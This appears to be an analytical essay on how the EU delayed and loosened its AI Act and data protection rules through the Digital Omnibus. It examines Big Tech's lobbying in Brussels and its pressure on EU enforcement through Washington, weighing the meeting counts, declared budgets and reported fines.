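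The delay in writing the standards is better evidence for the Commission's side, because it does not depend on anyone's account of their own motives. According to MoFo's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, the European committee writing them indicated that the full set might not be ready before December 2026, four months after most of the high-risk duties were supposed to begin. Many governments were also late to name the authorities that would enforce the Act. Some of the delay was the Commission's fault, since it was still preparing its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. The EU would therefore have had good reason to change the date even without lobbying.

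However, late standards do not explain the length of the delay. If the standards had arrived in December 2026 and the Commission had confirmed them at once, the duties for listed uses would have started in June 2027 under its proposal, six months earlier than they now will. Late standards also do not explain the attempt to end registration, which the Commission justified by citing what registration costs companies.

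European manufacturers probably had more influence on the final negotiations than Big Tech did. The machinery exemption, which came out of the talks that had stalled over regulated products, mainly helps companies that build or equip factories. Stan (2026) wrote in *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict-of-interest fire* that Siemens, the German industrial group, had "helped gut the AI Act" weeks before the Commission chose the company's chair, Jim Hagemann Snabe, to advise it on industrial AI. Critics objected that the lobby that had weakened the rules would now help write policy. The exemption is in Siemens's interest, but that alone does not show that the company secured it, just as the campaigners' matches do not prove their case against Google.

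In November 2025, an FT feature, "How the EU botched its attempt to regulate AI", examined problems with the law itself. It quoted Patrick Van Eecke, a partner at the law firm Cooley. Cooley's notice, *How the EU Botched Its Attempt to Regulate AI*, summarises his argument that the Commission's "fundamental error" was to treat AI as a product when it is a process that keeps changing.

The high-risk rules follow the model of EU product safety law. A manufacturer builds to a standard, shows that the product conforms and then sells it. This works well for a lift, whose design seldom changes after installation. But developers may update an AI system every few weeks, and someone has to decide whether each update is a significant change that brings new duties. The model also makes the law dependent on technical standards, so when the standards were late, the high-risk rules were delayed too.

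Van Eecke's criticism helps to explain why the Act was hard to apply on time, but the 2026 law did little to address it. Parliament and Council kept the product model and gave companies more time to comply. They even made the exception for older systems depend on an unchanged design. If bad design had been the main reason for the omnibus, the law would probably have changed more of the Act's design and relied less on delay. Companies could cite the Act's weaknesses as a respectable argument for postponement, and some of those companies had wanted weaker rules anyway.

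### The data protection rules

The other half of the Digital Omnibus is not yet law. It would amend the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, and the rules on cookies and reporting cyber incidents. Member governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The next step is trilogue negotiations, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

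The governments rejected one of the most disputed changes. The Commission had proposed that information would no longer count as personal data for a company that could not identify the person, even if another company could. DigitalEurope had asked for a similar change for data in which a code replaces a person's name. The Council would keep the current definition of personal data and add wording on how such coding works, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Helen McEntee, the Irish minister who spoke for the Council, said the agreement would simplify the rules while "maintaining high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights".

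AI developers fared better on training data. The Commission had proposed letting them rely on their "legitimate interest" to train models on personal data without asking for consent, though people could opt out. CCIA and DigitalEurope had lobbied for this. The Council also wants to make such training easier, and Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects its position to cause controversy because it weakens data protection. In *KI*, the privacy group noyb had attacked a leaked text by the Irish presidency on the same subject, calling the plan a "digital expropriation" of Europeans and accusing the presidency of putting AI companies' profits before fundamental rights.

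The GDPR changes were still only planned on 17 November 2026, when the German news site netzpolitik.org, in its *Digitaler Omnibus* coverage, reported on a study by the European Trade Union Institute. The study concluded that the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights. Uber drivers, for example, have used requests for their own data to defend their rights at work, and the proposed limits on such requests could make it harder to uncover employers' misuse of data.

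## Meetings in Brussels and pressure through Washington

Google had 22 meetings with EU policymakers about the Digital Omnibus, according to a count the FT published at the start of October 2026. In total, Google and its subsidiaries had met senior Commission officials and MEPs 302 times since the European elections of June 2024. Apple had 257 such meetings and Amazon 239, and all three had more than any European company.

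Meetings like these leave a public record. US technology groups have also asked the US government to press the EU on their behalf, and the public has learned about that mostly from journalists.

### What the meetings add up to

The FT's count covers nearly 28 months, in which Google averaged about 11 meetings a month. The 22 meetings on the Digital Omnibus made up only 7 per cent of Google's total, partly because the Commission did not publish the package until November 2025. If all 22 took place after publication and Google kept to its average, they made up nearly a fifth of its meetings between then and the end of the count. Google, Apple and Amazon also discussed planned cloud rules and children's safety online, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple ranks among Brussels’ most active corporate lobbyists, outpacing Europe’s industrial giants* (2026).

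The environmental group WWF had the most meetings, with 431, and Amazon ranked 14th, according to iMagazine's *Apple jednym z największych korporacyjnych lobbystów w Brukseli* (2026). Transport & Environment, which campaigns for cleaner transport, had 410. Only three European companies, TotalEnergies, Volkswagen and Airbus, were in the top 20.

Andersen notes that environmental groups have struggled to stop several changes to EU climate policy despite all those meetings. The number of meetings is therefore poor evidence of influence. Which politicians a lobbyist can meet may matter more. Transport & Environment said it had become harder to meet members of the European People's Party, the Parliament's largest group, which has pushed to cut paperwork for companies. US businesses met politicians of all camps. The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU had at least 22 meetings about other omnibus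 laws, which would loosen rules in areas such as pesticides. Its head, Malte Lohan, said that Europeans wanted simpler rules too.

WWF's first place is also a poor measure of the balance between business and its critics. Companies and trade associations accounted for more than 63 per cent of all meetings with registered organisations, but their meetings were spread over many more names. The share of meetings with commissioners' personal staff that went to non-governmental organisations fell from 22 per cent under von der Leyen's first Commission to 16 per cent under her second, according to Table.Media figures quoted in LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026).

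The campaigners' meetings may still have had some effect despite the defeats, since climate policy might have changed even more without them. Similarly, nobody knows what the Commission would have proposed in the Digital Omnibus if Google had stayed away.

An earlier count by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, quoted by 9to5Mac, covers January to June 2025. The table shows it beside the FT's figures and the companies' declared budgets.

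| Company | Meetings since June 2024 (FT) | With senior Commission staff, January–June 2025 | With MEPs, January–June 2025 | Declared yearly lobbying budget, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 302 | 35 | 47 | €5.5–6 million |
| Apple | 257 | 29 | 47 | €8–9 million |
| Amazon | 239 | 43 | 49 | €9–10 million |
| Meta | fewer than Apple | 27 | 63 | €10 million or more |
| Microsoft | fewer than Apple | 36 | 34 | about €7 million |

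In the first half of 2025, Amazon and Meta each had more meetings than Google, so the ranking depends on the dates. Google had 82 meetings in those six months, or nearly 14 a month, which is more than its average in the FT's count. The FT's period includes the second half of 2024, when the new Parliament and Commission were just starting work.

Mixing up the two periods can produce a false trend. Martin (2026) wrote in *Lobbying* that Apple's meetings had tripled since the previous year's figures. If those figures were the campaigners' count of 76 meetings, Martin compared a total for nearly 28 months with one for six, and Apple's monthly average fell from almost 13 to about 9.

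### What the records leave out

The FT called its figures estimates, as it had found wrong and incomplete entries in the meeting records. Its journalists reviewed the material by hand and checked some of the results. MEPs had also held about 29,000 meetings with organisations that are not in the Transparency Register. These organisations may include town councils and embassies with no connection to corporate lobbying, as well as groups that represent companies. Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, wants stricter rules on which organisations MEPs and their staff may meet.

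The Commission's records also cover only meetings with senior people, so the campaign groups think their own totals are too low. A company can talk to the junior official who is drafting a law, when the text is easiest to change, without leaving a trace in the database. A count of meetings also leaves out other kinds of contact, such as an email in which Microsoft told the Commission that faster permits for data centres were a "strategic priority". While the Commission was drafting the Digital Omnibus, it held five workshops to hear about problems with the existing rules. Of the 138 participants, 114 were companies and nine were civil society organisations, according to LobbyControl.

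Companies do not always lobby under their own names. In September 2024 Meta coordinated an open letter, "EU needs AI", that was presented as representing European businesses. LobbyControl says that Meta employed, financed or had a close partnership with at least a third of the letter's supporters.

American companies are also hard to separate from European ones. In *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm*, Kitson (2026) describes how the Dutch business site Emerce analysed Commission meetings. From 2025 to September 2026, US companies had 5.5 meetings per registered company and European ones had 2.4, a ratio of about 2.3. But Google, Amazon and Meta are registered at European addresses. Without such groups, the ratio falls to 1.6.

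Raphaël Kergueno of Transparency International told the FT that policymakers "seem to be giving more access to U.S. companies". The numbers are consistent with that, but the public databases list only meetings that took place. A company that asks for twice as many meetings will probably get more, even if officials treat everyone alike. A record of refused requests would help to settle whether officials favour US companies. The Commission also has to deal with the companies it regulates, and most of the gatekeepers are American. Apple and Amazon told the FT that they talk to policymakers about subjects that matter to their customers and businesses.

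*Who really has the EU's ear?* (Kergueno, 2026) introduced Integrity Watch EU, a free tool that combines the Transparency Register with the meeting data. The tool updates daily, so a later search will give higher totals than the FT's.

### Budgets and staff

Companies declare their lobbying costs in the register as a range. Apple's is €8 million to €9 million, so some reports give the lower figure and others the higher. The choice of figure affects the claim, based on the FT's count, that Apple spends more than TotalEnergies, Volkswagen and Airbus combined. Those three spend up to €8.7 million between them, so Apple spends more if its figure is €9 million but may not if it is €8 million.

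Reports also disagree about Google's budget, which Andersen puts at €5.5 million to €6 million and Kitson at €4.5 million. The higher figure is probably the current one. Using register data from May 2026, LobbyControl found that Google had raised its declared budget by €1 million in a year, which matches the gap between €4.5 million and €5.5 million. With either figure, Google had the most meetings of the five Big Tech groups and declared the smallest budget.

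Meta declares €10 million or more, so its true spending could be much higher. Martin reports that Apple declares the equivalent of 8.4 full-time lobbyists. Its budget comes to nearly €1 million per lobbyist, so much of the money presumably goes to things like consultants and trade association fees.

The most often quoted figure for the whole industry's lobbying spending is €151 million a year. It comes from an October 2025 study by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which added up the declared budgets of 733 digital companies and associations (TechCentral.ie, 2025). The total had risen by a third from €113 million in 2023, and by more than half in four years, according to *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025). The industry has an estimated 890 full-time lobbyists, compared with 720 MEPs, and 437 of the lobbyists have badges for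 the Parliament, according to Digital Watch's summary of the study, *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*.

In this study, the campaigners added up lobbying budgets in a single industry, including those of many small organisations, whereas the FT counted meetings and ranked organisations from every field. The €151 million total may count some money twice if a company's budget includes its fees to an association that declares its own budget.

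LobbyControl's June 2026 report gives a much lower figure for the technology industry, €73 million, because it covers only the 23 companies and associations that declare lobbying budgets of at least €1 million. Their combined budget has grown by 58 per cent since 2020. Amazon's rose most, by €7.25 million, to €9 million.

All these budgets are the organisations' own estimates. The campaigners suspect under-reporting, but they also found mistakes that inflated the figures. At least 16 of the 189 business entries with budgets of €1 million or more looked implausibly high, so the campaigners left them out.

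### Asking Washington for help

Meetings between leading US technology companies and MEPs rose from 37.1 a month to 44.5 after the January 2025 inauguration of Donald Trump, a president sympathetic to Big Tech, according to The Parliament Magazine's *5 things to know about U.S. lobbying in Brussels*. The five largest companies met MEPs more often than the US Mission to the EU and the American Chamber of Commerce combined.

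Meta was open about using both routes. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, Joel Kaplan said the company would turn to Trump whenever it felt EU rules discriminated against it. A week later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, urged US senators to push back against laws such as the Digital Services Act.

Moens's reporting in 2025 covered this second route. The FT reported that Zuckerberg had raised the Digital Markets Act with Trump himself. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Patriquin (2025) summarises in *Mark Zuckerberg attempts to recruit Trump in fight against the EU*, Zuckerberg wanted the administration to oppose an imminent Commission ruling on whether Meta had to offer a version of Facebook and Instagram without personalised advertising. Meta said that offering one would hurt its profits.

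The Commission still fined Meta €200 million on 23 April 2025 over its "pay or consent" system, under which users had to pay or else let Meta use their personal data for advertising. It also fined Apple €500 million for preventing app developers from steering customers to cheaper deals outside its App Store. Fortune (2025) reported that these were the first fines under the Digital Markets Act. Both were far below the legal maximum of 10 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. The Commission may have kept them low to avoid provoking Trump, or out of caution about a new law that the courts had barely tested.

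Zuckerberg visited Trump again in August 2025, this time to discuss taxes on digital services. Days later Trump threatened extra tariffs on countries that kept such taxes, according to Reuters' *Meta's Zuckerberg pressed Trump on digital taxes before tariff threat* (2025), which cites Bloomberg. The timing suggests the visit had some effect, though Trump had fought European digital taxes in his first term and may have needed little persuading.

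### Delays, and fines that came anyway

The case of X, Elon Musk's social network, is better evidence that Washington's pressure affected enforcement. In July 2025 the FT reported that the Commission had stalled an inquiry into X under the transparency rules of the Digital Services Act while it tried to finish trade talks with the United States. Officials had hoped to conclude the inquiry before the summer break, but now wanted to see how the talks turned out.

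The EU and the United States reached a trade deal later that month, yet the Commission took until December to fine X €120 million, so the talks cannot explain the whole delay. Officials may have feared that Washington would retaliate even after a deal, and they had reason to. By August the Trump administration was considering sanctions on officials responsible for the Digital Services Act, which it said censored Americans. After the fine, it barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the law, from entering the United States.

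At the end of August 2025, Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, told the FT that the EU must be ready to abandon the trade deal if Trump acted on his threats against its digital rules. She took a firmer line than the Commission did in the X case. But a week later the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for favouring its own advertising technology. Trump threatened a trade investigation in response, and the EU did not leave the deal that year.

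The new US ambassador to the EU, Andrew Puzder, also pressed Washington's demands in a 2025 FT interview. In June 2026, the EU's simplification plans covered the AI Act but still formally left out the two platform laws, which US officials had complained about most. LobbyControl acknowledges this but says the Commission is delaying and weakening enforcement of the two laws.

Its main example is a second Google case, this time under the Digital Markets Act. In March 2026 von der Leyen reportedly stepped in to postpone a fine of about €1 billion because she feared US retaliation. The Commission imposed the fine in July, ordering Google to pay €890 million, as Santucci (2026) reported in *Storia vecchia, nuovo caso. L'Ue infligge una multa da 890 milioni*. The US government strongly criticised the fine and called for a more constructive relationship, according to Santucci (2026) in *Adesso basta.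 Gli Usa alzano la voce contro Bruxelles dopo le multe*.

In both the X and Google cases, the Commission delayed a decision at a delicate moment in relations with Washington and later imposed a fine. The EU did not give up enforcement, but the delay was still a concession, because a company can keep earning money from a disputed practice while it waits, and its competitors may not survive the delay.

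The EU also planned at least one new restriction. In September 2025 the FT reported that it was moving to keep Big Tech groups, including Google, Apple, Meta and Amazon, out of a planned system for sharing financial data. The system would let customers allow a bank or insurer to pass their data to another company, which could then offer them advice or a better product. Germany supported the exclusion, and European banks stood to benefit from it because the US groups could have used the data to compete with them. Negotiators were still working on the law at the time, so the exclusion was not final. The plan does suggest that US pressure works less well when a European industry wants the opposite.

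### The argument about free speech

In 2026 Moens and her FT colleague Hannah Murphy wrote about the transatlantic dispute over free speech, in which the companies have mixed interests. Zuckerberg has made Washington's argument himself, complaining of European laws "institutionalizing censorship". But the fines on Meta and Apple had little to do with online speech. Meta's concerned personal data and advertising, and Apple's concerned payments outside its App Store.

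A company can gain if its complaint about censorship leads the US government to attack EU digital rules in general, but a quarrel over speech can also hurt the company by making it harder for European politicians to compromise without appearing to give in to Trump. Meta still earns a large part of its income in Europe and has to deal with the Commission whatever Washington does. In December 2025, the month the United States barred Breton, Meta agreed to let EU users choose advertising based on less of their personal data.
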